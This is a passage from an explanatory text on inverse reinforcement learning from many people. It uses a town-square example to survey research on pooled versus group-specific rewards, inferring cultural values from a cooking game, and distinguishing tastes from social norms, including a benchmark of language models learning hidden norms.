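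### Checking the crowd against one's own lunches

The newcomer can also leave the bench and eat. She can't measure the gaps precisely from a few meals of her own, but they can help her decide whom to learn from. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a bandit learner that does this. It observes its own rewards and the other agents' actions, but not their rewards, and it has no information about whether any of them is competent or has the same goals.

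The learner first works out $\pi_{\text{TS}}$, its own Thompson-sampling probability for each arm. It then estimates each other agent's policy $\hat{\pi}_i$ from that agent's choices, giving recent ones more weight. For each agent it calculates

$$Z_i = \sum_a \pi_{\text{TS}}(a)\,\hat{\pi}_i(a)^{1/c},$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight its own experience gets. $Z_i$ is large if agent $i$ concentrates on options that the learner also thinks are good. Mirzaei and colleagues call $-c\log Z_i$ the agent's *free energy*, by analogy with physics, and the learner follows the agent with the lowest. It then chooses each arm with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{TS}}(a)\,\hat{\pi}_i(a)^{1/c}$. If its own policy has the lowest free energy, it simply relies on that.

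Suppose that after a few lunches the newcomer thinks A has a 50% chance of being the best stall, B 30% and C 20%. One resident eats at A 80% of the time and another eats at C 80% of the time, and each splits the rest equally between the other two stalls. With $c = 0.5$, $Z$ is 0.325 for the first resident, 0.136 for the second and 0.160 for the newcomer's own policy. She follows the first resident because his $Z$ is the highest, and she now goes to A 98% of the time. If the second resident were the only other person on the square, she would ignore him because his $Z$ is lower than that of her own policy. Before she had eaten anything, both residents would have had the same $Z$, so she would have had no reason to prefer either.

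Mirzaei and colleagues tested the learner on ten arms, the best of which paid off 90% of the time. Most tests used 500 runs of 2,000 choices each. When the only other agent chose at random or always picked the worst arm, the learner soon fell back on its own experience and did about as well as ordinary Thompson sampling. Two earlier methods did badly in societies with one relevant agent among several random and misleading ones, because they assume that other agents' choices are good on average. But when the other agent was a perfect expert, one of these methods tended to do better than the learner unless the researchers adjusted the learner's settings.

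The learner also benefited from watching agents that were no better than itself. It had lower regret than a solo Thompson sampler even when the agent it watched used a weaker learning rule, because that agent was sometimes luckier. In another test, three agents each chose from their own set of three arms, and only one agent's set included the learner's best arm. The learner identified that agent and gained most in the first 200 choices, when it had the least experience of its own.

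With this method, the newcomer learns whom to follow but must work out the rewards from her own meals. Mirzaei and colleagues also tested only one social learner at a time. If every resident used the same rule, the man she chose to follow might be following somebody else, and several people who seemed to confirm her judgement might all have copied him.

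## Deciding whether the crowd shares one reward

Pooling the residents' histories helps the newcomer only if they want much the same things. If they don't, watching more of them makes her more certain of a reward function that may describe none of them. Before she pools their histories, she has to decide how much their rewards may differ.

Suppose she describes each option by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as price and spiciness, and resident $m$ by a list of weights $w_m$, so that $R_m(s,a) = w_m^\top \phi(s,a)$. She can then choose among four models:

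- Everybody has the same weights, $w_m = w$. All the visits go into one estimate, so she needs little data from each person. This is reasonable for aims that hardly vary, such as getting across town quickly.
- The weights scatter around common ones, $w_m = w^* + \eta_m$, where $\eta_m$ is the resident's personal deviation. People broadly agree, but no two are exactly alike.
- The town contains a few groups, and $w_m = w_{z_m}$, where $z_m$ is the resident's group. Vegetarians and meat-eaters may differ sharply, with few people in between.
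- Everybody shares one part of the reward and adds a part of his own, $R_m = R_0 + \alpha_m \tilde{R}_m$. All tennis players want to win, but some prefer to rush the net.

A *hierarchical model* has room for all four. It treats each resident's weights as a draw from a distribution $p(w \mid \theta)$ that describes the town, and his history as a result of those weights:

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \int P(h_m \mid w_m)\, p(w_m \mid \theta)\, dw_m.$$

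If $p$ puts all its probability on one point, the residents have a common reward. If $p$ is a bell curve, their rewards vary around a common one, and if $p$ spreads its probability over $K$ separate points, the residents form $K$ groups.

The model also determines how much weight to give one person's record. Suppose the town's average gap between A and B is 0.3, and individual gaps vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. One man's lunches give an estimated gap of −0.1, which suggests that he prefers B, with a standard error of 0.4. If individual gaps and estimation errors both follow bell curves, his record gets a weight of $0.2^2 / (0.2^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.2$. The newcomer's best estimate is $0.2 \times (-0.1) + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.22$, so she should still guess that he prefers A. If she had seen sixteen times as many lunches with the same estimated gap, the standard error would fall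 to 0.1 and her best estimate to −0.02.

### A compromise that nobody chooses

In the evening the residents gather on the square. A band plays at the left end, the right end is quiet, and the middle has some of both. Sixty percent of the residents value the left at 10, the middle at 7 and the right at 0. The other 40% value the left at 0, the middle at 7 and the right at 10.

If everyone goes to their favourite place, 60% go left, 40% go right and nobody goes to the middle. A newcomer who infers one reward function from these counts ranks the middle last. Yet the middle's average value is 7, compared with $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ for the left and $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ for the right. If the town could afford only one bench, the middle would be the best place for it.

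A single reward still misrepresents the residents when their choices are somewhat noisy. If they are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, each spends 95% of his evenings at his favourite end and 5% in the middle. The pooled shares are 57% left, 38% right and 5% middle. From the logarithms of these shares, the newcomer infers that the middle's reward is 2.5 below the left's, but averaged over the residents it is 1 above.

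The mistake can be stranger when the reward depends on features. Suppose the left end has 10 units of music, the right end has 10 units of quiet, and the middle has 7 of each. The larger group gives music a weight of 1 and quiet a weight of 0, and the smaller group does the reverse. A single pair of weights, −0.55 for music and −0.59 for quiet, fits the pooled shares exactly. The newcomer would conclude that the town dislikes both, because people avoid the middle, which has the most music and quiet combined.

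She can see that something is wrong when she looks at individuals. If every resident chose left, right and middle with the pooled probabilities, only about one person in 15,000 would go twenty evenings without visiting the right end, but in this town nearly 60% do. The single reward also predicts individuals badly. Her best guess from it is the left end for everybody, which is correct on 57% of evenings, while an observer who knew each person's group would be correct on 95%.

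Even if each resident chooses consistently, their tastes may not differ. Some residents with identical tastes settle on the worse of two stalls because they had bad luck with their trial meals. The newcomer can check this by looking at more patient residents. After 200 trial meals at each stall, hardly anyone would choose the worse one because of bad luck, so if many of these residents still chose B, luck could not be the reason. A resident may also go to the right end every evening because he lives next to it.

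Even after separating the groups, she may not know exactly how much each person values the middle. If a man always goes left, she learns only that he values the middle at less than 10. To learn that he values it at 7, she needs to see him go there occasionally, or to know the features and assume that his reward is a weighted sum of them.

The average of 7 also depends on counting everyone's points equally. We can't tell from behaviour whether a quiet-lover's 10 means as much as a music-lover's. If the quiet-lovers cared $k$ times as much, the middle would have the highest average only for $k$ between about 0.64 and 3.5. The left end would have the highest average for smaller $k$, and the right end for larger $k$.

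### Like-minded teachers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies the second model, in which rewards scatter around a common one. Each demonstrator behaves optimally for their own weights $w_m = w^* + \eta_m$, where the deviations $\eta_m$ are independent draws from the same distribution. The observer wants a policy that is good for the common weights $w^*$. To explain why a crowd might fit this model, the paper cites the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar. On this view, people share a set of moral rules but apply them imperfectly, much as fluent speakers make grammatical mistakes.

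Their first result concerns algorithms that match average feature counts, as the maximum-entropy method does. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ is expected to collect. The total reward of $\pi$ under the common weights is $w^{*\top}\mu(\pi)$. If $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over the demonstrators, any policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\big|w^{*\top}\mu(\pi) - w^{*\top}\bar{\mu}\big| \le \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \bar{\mu}\|.$$

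A policy that collects nearly the same features as the average demonstrator therefore earns nearly the same reward, and the observer can find such a policy without knowing $w^*$. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this argument for a single demonstrator and adds that many different weights usually lead to the same feature counts. So matching feature counts is a better guide to how to act than to what people value.

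The guarantee can require a large crowd. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards scaled so that no policy can earn more than about 17 in total, the observer needs about 80,000 demonstrators and 38 actions from each, according to the formula of Noothigattu and colleagues. The observer's policy then comes within 1 of the average demonstrator's reward with 95% confidence.

Doing as well as the average demonstrator is useful if the average demonstrator does well. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the common weights. Resident $m$ prefers his own policy $\pi_m$ under his own weights, so $w_m^\top \mu(\pi_m) \ge w_m^\top \mu(\pi^*)$. Substituting $w_m = w^* + \eta_m$ and rearranging gives

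$$w^{*\top}\big(\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\pi_m)\big) \le \eta_m^\top\big(\mu(\pi_m) - \mu(\pi^*)\big).$$

By the common standard, a demonstrator loses at most what his personal deviation adds to his own choice, so he loses little if the deviation is small. Noothigattu and colleagues bound the expected loss for a broad class of deviations, and in the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of features. It doesn't shrink as more demonstrators join, because each still follows his own tastes.

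The residents on the square in the evening are too divided for this approach to work well. Their average weights are 0.6 for music and 0.4 for quiet. An observer who matches their feature counts goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. By the average weights, this is worth $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 4 = 5.2$, while always going to the middle would be worth 7.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that no algorithm can always recover the common weights, using a problem with one state and three options. Each option is the favourite of exactly a third of the population, although one is better than the others under the common weights. A different set of common weights produces the same thirds with a different best option. An observer with unlimited data can't tell the two cases apart, so no algorithm can be sure of beating the average demonstrator in both.

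When the data do determine the best option, an observer can sometimes find it even if few people choose it. Noothigattu and colleagues show how for the one-state case, which they call the *inverse multi-armed bandit problem*. They assume that personal deviations follow a bell curve of the same width for every feature. Any candidate weights $w$ then imply a share $Q(w)_k$ of people whose favourite is option $k$. The observer looks for the weights that best reproduce the observed shares $\tilde{Q}_k$ by minimising

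$$-\sum_k \tilde{Q}_k \log Q(w)_k.$$

This problem has no false minima if the options differ in enough independent ways, which requires the number of features to be at least the number of options minus one. The observer then searches for other weights that give the same shares but a different best option. If no such weights exist, she has found the best option.

They tested this on three options with features $(1, 1)$, $(2, -\delta)$ and $(-\delta, 2)$ and common weights of $(1, 1)$. The first option is a compromise worth 2, and the two specialised options are each worth $2 - \delta$. When $\delta = 0.5$ and each person's weights deviate from the common ones with a standard deviation of 1, only about 22% of people prefer the compromise, while 39% prefer each of the others, so an observer who picks the most popular option is nearly always wrong. With 500 simulated people, the algorithm found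 the compromise every time, except when $\delta$ was very close to zero and almost nobody chose it.

If tastes followed a bell curve, many residents would care about both music and quiet, and the method would find a good bench in the middle of the square. In a town with two separate camps, no one cares about both, so the method's estimate of how good the middle is would rest on a false assumption.

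### Finding groups from behaviour

If the newcomer suspects separate camps but has no list of who belongs to which, she can infer the groups and their rewards together. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces the standard method to work by Babeş and colleagues in 2011. The algorithm, *expectation-maximisation* (EM), starts from a rough guess and repeats two steps:

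1. For each resident, it computes the probability that he belongs to each group, given the current rewards. If group $k$ makes up a share $\omega_k$ of the town, this is
$$r_{mk} = \frac{\omega_k\, P(h_m \mid R_k)}{\sum_j \omega_j\, P(h_m \mid R_j)}.$$
2. It re-estimates each group's reward from all the histories, weighted by these probabilities, and updates the group sizes.

Suppose the newcomer first guesses that there are two equal groups. One goes left on 50% of evenings and right on 20%, and the other does the reverse. She has seen one man at the left end three times. This is $(0.5/0.2)^3 \approx 16$ times as likely if he is in the first group as if he is in the second, so he has a 94% probability of being in the first. When she refits the rewards, he counts almost entirely towards that group, which raises its estimated share of left visits. After a few rounds the two groups separate.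 EM can settle on a poor solution, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

The number of groups is harder to choose, because adding a group never makes the best fit worse. With one group per resident, the newcomer would learn from each person alone again. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) counters this by subtracting a penalty from the fit for every extra parameter. Another remedy is a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for an unseen group. Choi and Kim introduced it to IRL in 2012 so that the observer needn't fix the number of groups in advance.

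Mixtures can also find groups that differ in something other than taste. Two residents with the same tastes but different values of $\beta$ visit the stalls in different proportions, and a method that assumes one $\beta$ for everybody would put them in different taste groups. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, therefore let both vary. Their model pairs each of $K$ reward functions with each of $H$ levels of randomness:

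$$P(h_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{H} \omega_{kj}\, P(h_m \mid R_k, \beta_j).$$

They prove that, under certain conditions, long enough histories determine the rewards, the levels of randomness and how many there are of each. The observer has to know how actions change the state, and every reward function has to be centred and scaled to a standard size. Behaviour alone can't distinguish a resident who cares half as much about the food from one who has the same tastes but chooses less consistently, so the scaling treats the first as the second.

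Zhu and colleagues applied the model to 140 yearly tracks of autumn migration from 79 white storks. BIC favoured four reward functions and three levels of randomness over models with a single level of randomness. Younger birds more often belonged to a group that headed south-west, and older birds to one that tended to stay in the north. Among birds with the same inferred reward, those with more random movements tended to be farther ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that leading storks search for rising air and the birds behind use them as a guide. If that explains the pattern, some of what the model treats as randomness is exploration, and some of the regularity comes from following other birds.

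### A shared part and a personal part

Giving each group an entirely separate reward discards whatever members of different groups have in common. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) keeps this shared part by giving every demonstrator the same task reward $R_0$ and adding a separate reward for the demonstrator's strategy. The same total reward can be split between the two in many ways, so the algorithm penalises large strategy rewards. Whatever all the strategies share then tends to end up in $R_0$.

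One test of the method used a simulation in which programs had to keep a pole upright on a cart, using 20 strategies such as leaning the pole to one side. The inferred task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one. A standard method that fitted one reward to all the demonstrations reached only 0.51, because it mixed the task with some of the strategies. For a simulated hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 for the new method and 0.89 for the standard one. In another test, ten people guided a robot arm through three kinds of table-tennis stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls it received.

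The method has two advantages that the newcomer lacks. The algorithm was given the strategy used in each demonstration, and Chen and colleagues assume that all demonstrators do nearly as well as possible by the shared reward. That assumption is plausible for people returning a ball. On the square in the evening, the shared part could be the average rewards for the three places, 6, 4 and 7, with personal parts of +4, −4 and 0 for music-lovers and −6, +6 and 0 for quiet-lovers. But the quiet-lovers choose the place with the lowest shared reward, so an observer who assumed their choice was nearly optimal by that reward would infer the wrong shared reward.

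The second part of the reward can also belong to the task instead of the person. A household robot should handle things carefully whether it is mopping or taking out the rubbish. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, assume that the observer knows the reward for each task and wants to learn the shared part. In their simulations, the shared part rewarded a robot arm for moving at a certain speed. When the observer saw experts perform a single task, the learned reward correlated with the true one at only 0.18. When it saw several tasks, the correlation was 0.88 on a task it had never seen. An observer can separate a shared part from the rest only if the rest varies, so a newcomer who met only music-lovers could not tell which of their tastes the whole town shares.

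### Shared meanings, different priorities

People may agree on what counts as quiet and disagree on how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, build a model of a society on this distinction and apply it to people's choices between train routes. A second study, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extends it to sequences of actions. The whole society shares a *grounding*, a list of reward functions that measure how well each action serves each value. Each group has its own weights $W_k$ on those values, and a member of group $z_m$ has the reward

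$$R_m(s,a) = W_{z_m}^\top\, \mathbf{R}(s,a), \qquad \mathbf{R}(s,a) = \big(R_{v_1}(s,a), \ldots, R_{v_n}(s,a)\big).$$

On the square, the grounding is the amount of music and quiet at each place. One group values only music, with weights of $(1, 0)$, and the other values only quiet, with weights of $(0, 1)$.

Two measures guide the choice of groups. *Representativeness* is the share of a person's preferences between pairs of options that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over everyone. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar groups disagree. Music-lovers rank the places left, middle, right and quiet-lovers rank them right, middle, left, so the two groups disagree about every pair. Splitting people into these two groups therefore scores 1 on both measures. A single group does best by adopting the majority's ranking, which has a representativeness of 0.6 because it gets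 every minority preference wrong. The algorithm looks for a good trade-off between the two measures by reassigning people and refitting weights, much as EM does.

Unlike the newcomer, who only watches, the algorithm asks agents which of two courses of action they prefer overall, and which better serves each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that learning from behaviour alone is risky, because the observer may learn to recognise the best actions without learning how the others compare. For example, nobody goes to the middle of the square, but a quiet-lover could easily report that he prefers it to the band.

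The researchers tested the method on two simulated societies. In one, firefighters weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, drivers weigh reaching their destination against safety and comfort. A fifth of the behaviour the agents compared was random. The rival method in the table learns rewards for the values but doesn't group the agents as it learns, so the researchers sorted them into groups afterwards.

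| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the method found, over ten runs | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness on new comparisons | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Representativeness of the rival method | 0.922 | 0.890 |

The method predicted the drivers' preferences well with far fewer groups than the drivers had sets of weights. The learned grounding matched the agents' own judgements about the two firefighting values on 97% and 95% of comparisons. For the drivers, it matched on 89% of comparisons for reaching the destination, 88% for safety and only 75% for comfort.

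In both societies, the two most similar groups disagreed on fewer than 5% of comparisons on average, and groups with different weights sometimes behaved the same way. The simulated agents also shared a grounding only because the researchers gave them all the same one. In a real town, people may disagree about what counts as safety, and a method that assumes shared meanings would have to treat that disagreement as error or as a difference in weights.

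### Two cultural groups in a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could learn a group's values by watching real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States through online platforms, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected more altruism from the Latino participants.

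Each participant played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a cook earns 10 points for every three-onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while a second cook in the adjoining kitchen had to walk much farther. Participants didn't know that this cook was a computer program. The cook signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge between the kitchens empty-handed. The participant could leave an onion there, but doing so took time away from making their own soups.

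Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the variation among individuals. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. If sharing in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time. This figure is approximate because the amount shared can't be negative, so the true distributions can't be exact bell curves.

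Oliveira and colleagues then fitted a reward function to each group with a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL. They used 2,958 short sequences from the first round, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment he put it in his own pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them he gave it away. The reward depended on 18 numbers:

- the player's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove (six numbers)
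- the direction he faced (four)
- where he was on the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand (four)
- whether there was an onion on the bridge, whether there were onions in the pot, whether he held an onion, and whether the other cook held one (four)

The researchers scaled the results so that onions in one's own pot were worth 1. On that scale, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward fitted to Latino participants and 0.08 in the one fitted to White participants. For comparison, it was worth 1 in a reward fitted only to sequences in which players gave the onion away, and 0 in one fitted only to sequences in which they kept it. In six new kitchen layouts, the reward fitted to Latino participants still favoured sharing more than the one fitted to White participants did.

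To test whether the values carried over to a different decision, the researchers gave the same numbers to programs that had to choose between keeping and donating money. The program starts with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. Both pay random expenses at each of 100 steps, and occasionally the program receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2. The program can give away one unit at each step, and it loses a point whenever its balance reaches zero. The program with the Latino group's values donated more often than the one with the White group's, even when the researchers changed the length of the game and the expenses.

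This is weak evidence of transfer, because the researchers did the generalising themselves. They decided that "other agent has onion" corresponds to "other agent has the resource" and copied the weights across. A program that gets a reward of 0.27 for the other agent having money will tend to give more than one that gets 0.08. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have donated more than the White ones. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this in future and say a mismatch would show that the program had learned the culture wrongly.

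The study also takes as given the groups that a newcomer would have to discover. The researchers sorted people by the identity they reported and fitted one reward to each group, which is the pooled model applied twice. Because individuals in the two groups overlapped so much, a clustering method might well have divided participants by whether they shared, with members of both cultural groups in each cluster. The groups also had different proportions of women, 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones. Men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the cultural one. The cultural difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but they did not adjust for gender when fitting the rewards, so part of the contrast between 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect the mix of men and women.

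Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's account that a company could use this approach to teach a model a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. For that purpose, "local values" would have to mean more than a group average in a one-minute game. Participants earned the same pay whatever their score, so giving away an onion only lost them points. They made one kind of choice, and the people in each group did not live together as a community. The results do show that when groups differ modestly in average behaviour, IRL can infer reward functions that differ in the same direction.

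Even that difference between the cultural groups was no longer statistically significant by the third round. In the second round, participants moved to the less convenient kitchen, and a random half of them received onions from a program. When they returned to the better kitchen for the third round, those who had been helped shared significantly more than they had at first, while the others shared about as much as before. If a minute of being helped can change how much people share, the newcomer can't treat sharing as a fixed taste like a liking for the food at A. Sharing may depend on what people expect of each other.

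## Telling values from norms and from reactions to others

A player in the cooking game who gives up an onion may enjoy helping, may think people ought to help, or may be returning a favour. All three explanations fit the action, but they lead to different predictions if the circumstances change.

The fountain in the middle of the square raises the same problem. Its wide stone rim would make a good seat, yet hardly anybody eats lunch there. The residents may find the stone cold. They may share a *norm*, or rule about what people should do, against sitting there, perhaps because the fountain is a memorial. Or they may want to sit with their friends, who happen to be on the benches. If the town drops the rule, people who were only obeying it will start to use the rim, but people who dislike cold stone won't. If a few popular residents move to the rim, only those who were following their friends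 will join them. If there is a norm, a newcomer who doesn't mind cold stone and thinks the others avoid the rim only because it's cold may sit there and offend them.

A norm enters the choice model as a cost. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ breaks the norm in state $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C$ be how much breaking it costs a resident in guilt or reproach. Then

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[R(s,a) - C\,\nu(s,a)]\big).$$

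While the norm holds, the newcomer can learn only the difference $R - C\nu$. Suppose a resident chooses between the rim and a bench, with $\beta = 2$. If he likes them equally and there is no norm, he avoids the rim half the time. If the rim becomes worse by 1.47, he avoids it 95% of the time, whether the cause is a reproach or a cold seat.

### Ten people who avoid the same thing

The newcomer now watches ten residents have lunch beside the fountain, and all ten avoid the rim. She thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a norm. With the avoidance probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

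$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{ten avoid}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.95^{10}}{0.1 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.986.$$

This assumes the ten chose independently. If nine of them copied the first, she has seen one independent choice, and the probability of a norm is only 17%.

The 98.6% also depends on her leaving out the cold stone. Suppose she gives a shared dislike the same 10% prior as the norm and the same avoidance probability of 0.95, leaving 80% for neither. After ten avoiders, the norm and the dislike each have a probability of 49.7%. A thousand more avoiders wouldn't help her tell them apart, because each one multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

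She learns more when an eleventh resident does sit on the rim, because she can watch how the others react. Suppose a passer-by scolds him with probability 0.6 if there is a norm and 0.05 if there isn't.

| What she has seen | Norm | Shared dislike | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten residents avoid the rim | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| An eleventh sits there and a passer-by scolds him | 91.4% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
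| An eleventh sits there and nobody reacts | 27.1% | 64.5% | 8.4% |

An apology is evidence of the same kind, since a man who has only chosen an uncomfortable seat has nothing to apologise for. Private conduct also helps. If the norm works only through reproach, a resident alone on the square at dawn sits on the rim half the time, while one who dislikes cold stone sits there only 5% of the time. After the ten avoiders, seeing one resident sit there alone would raise the probability of a norm to 90%. Seeing a resident avoid the rim when alone is harder to interpret, because people obey some rules even when nobody is looking.

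An observer may wait a long time to see a violation in a community that mostly follows its norms, so Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, infer norms from agents who comply. Their program identifies an agent's goal, lists the other plans that would have achieved it, and notes anything in those plans that no agent ever does. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change in London, although they could, there may be a rule against it. An action that appears in every observed plan for a goal may be obligatory.

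The program avoids the newcomer's problem by assuming the observer already knows the natural rewards, such as which roads are full of potholes. An observer who didn't know about the potholes would infer a ban on driving there, just as the newcomer might infer a ban on sitting on cold stone.

### How people tell a rule from a wish

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people think of a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in a setting, while each person has his own desires. An observer can then combine evidence about the norm from people in different roles. In their model an actor with desire $D_1$ takes action $A_1$, and if he breaks the possible norm $N$, an onlooker with desire $D_2$ either objects or says nothing, which is $A_2$. After a violation, the observer's belief is

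$$P(N \mid A_1, A_2) \propto P(N) \sum_{D_1} P(D_1 \mid N)\,P(A_1 \mid D_1, N) \sum_{D_2} P(D_2 \mid N)\,P(A_2 \mid D_2, N).$$

In this model, the norm affects both what people want and what they do given what they want. Tan and Ong compared it with a version in which norms don't affect desires and another in which norms affect actions only through desires.

Two hundred American adults read two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops litter in front of Darcy. Some participants estimated the probabilities that the models need, and others judged how likely it was that the norm existed after each event. Participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after somebody broke it, but their estimates rose if the onlooker objected.

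Participants' estimates supported the full model, because they expected people to want different things if the norm existed, and to act differently even when they wanted the same things. The model's predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.94 on average, but the rival versions reached 0.93 and 0.91, and both did better on the tray story. Many participants were also nearly sure of both norms from the start, so the study is better evidence of how people revise their belief in a familiar rule than of how they discover an unknown one.

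If participants are right that norms change what people want, tastes and norms are partly the same thing. A resident who grew up with the fountain rule may have come to dislike the rim, and may keep avoiding it after the town drops the rule.

### Assuming that everybody else knows the rules

A newcomer could learn norms much faster if she took it for granted that the residents already know and mostly follow them. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, build agents that do this. Each agent plans for its own reward minus the expected cost of breaking the norms it believes in. It also assumes that everybody else plans in the same way and is certain of the norms. After seeing the others act, agent $i$ updates its belief in each possible norm $\nu$ separately:

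$$P^{t+1}(\nu) \propto P^{t}(\nu) \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{\exp Q^{\nu}(s, a_j)}{\sum_{a} \exp Q^{\nu}(s, a)}.$$

$Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to somebody who obeys $\nu$. The fraction is therefore a Boltzmann choice probability, which is low for actions that break the norm. The agent doesn't have to guess what each of the others believes about the rules, which makes the problem much smaller.

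They tested the agents in a simulated orchard. Apples give reward and grow back faster where other apples are left unpicked, but they grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted, and cleaning the river takes effort. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from somebody else's territory, an obligation for agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, and an obligation for farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. A fourth agent watched them and had to identify the five norms from 68 possibilities.

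It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error took millions. The group collected more reward with all five norms in force than with none, and far fewer of its apple fields dried up.

But the learner also came to believe in many false rules. After 300 steps it had acquired 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. A quarter of the way through, the share had been 47%, so it was picking up false rules faster than true ones. Some of these were near-duplicates of real norms, which it couldn't rule out because it updated each belief separately. Others covered situations that never arose. The experienced agents kept the river so clean that nobody moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving about at such times was forbidden.

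The learner also made the opposite mistake. It assumed that others do what the norms require. A farmer had to chase his cleaner to pay him and often failed, so the learner gave the obligation to pay a probability of only 0.4. The newcomer would make the same mistake if she saw residents leave litter on the ground and didn't notice that the bins were full.

The assumption that a community has shared norms is most wrong when nobody knows any. Oldenburg and Tan put three novice agents together without an experienced one. Each sometimes tried out rules that it thought might hold, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that they did. Without any punishment, the three came to agree on a set of norms, many of them useless, although they were built to want to comply. Their mistaken assumption had created the shared norms, so a newcomer can't conclude that anybody ever wanted a rule just because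 everyone follows it.

A group can also lose its norms. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot all its obligations even when they lived for 600. Each obligation applied to one role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also redrew the set of norms they would follow, and they often abandoned a long task before finishing it.

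### Learning from other people's reprimands

Oldenburg and Tan left out punishment, but *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it central to a test for language models. A model enters a small simulated community, such as a café or a clothing store, with errands to run and a hidden norm to discover. The 50 norms cover where people may walk, when they may move, how they queue and who may take which seat. When anyone breaks the norm, a red X marks the offender for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the model must use what it has concluded about the norm to complete new errands without a single violation.

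Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 55.3% of errands cleanly, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it reached 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from watching agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents break this rule 173 times without a penalty, but it revised the rule only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they relied either on what they saw others do or equally on that and their own mistakes.

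Li and colleagues also tested whether a model would mistake a common habit for a rule. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm. With public reprimands as evidence, it could distinguish a common habit from an enforced rule. A newcomer to a real town will find this harder, because disapproval there may be delayed, private or limited to a look.

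### Rules with no direct benefit

The norms in this test are deliberately arbitrary, so that models can't fall back on familiar customs. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls such norms *silly rules*. People may care deeply about a silly rule, such as a dress code, but obeying it doesn't directly benefit others, whereas obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, does.

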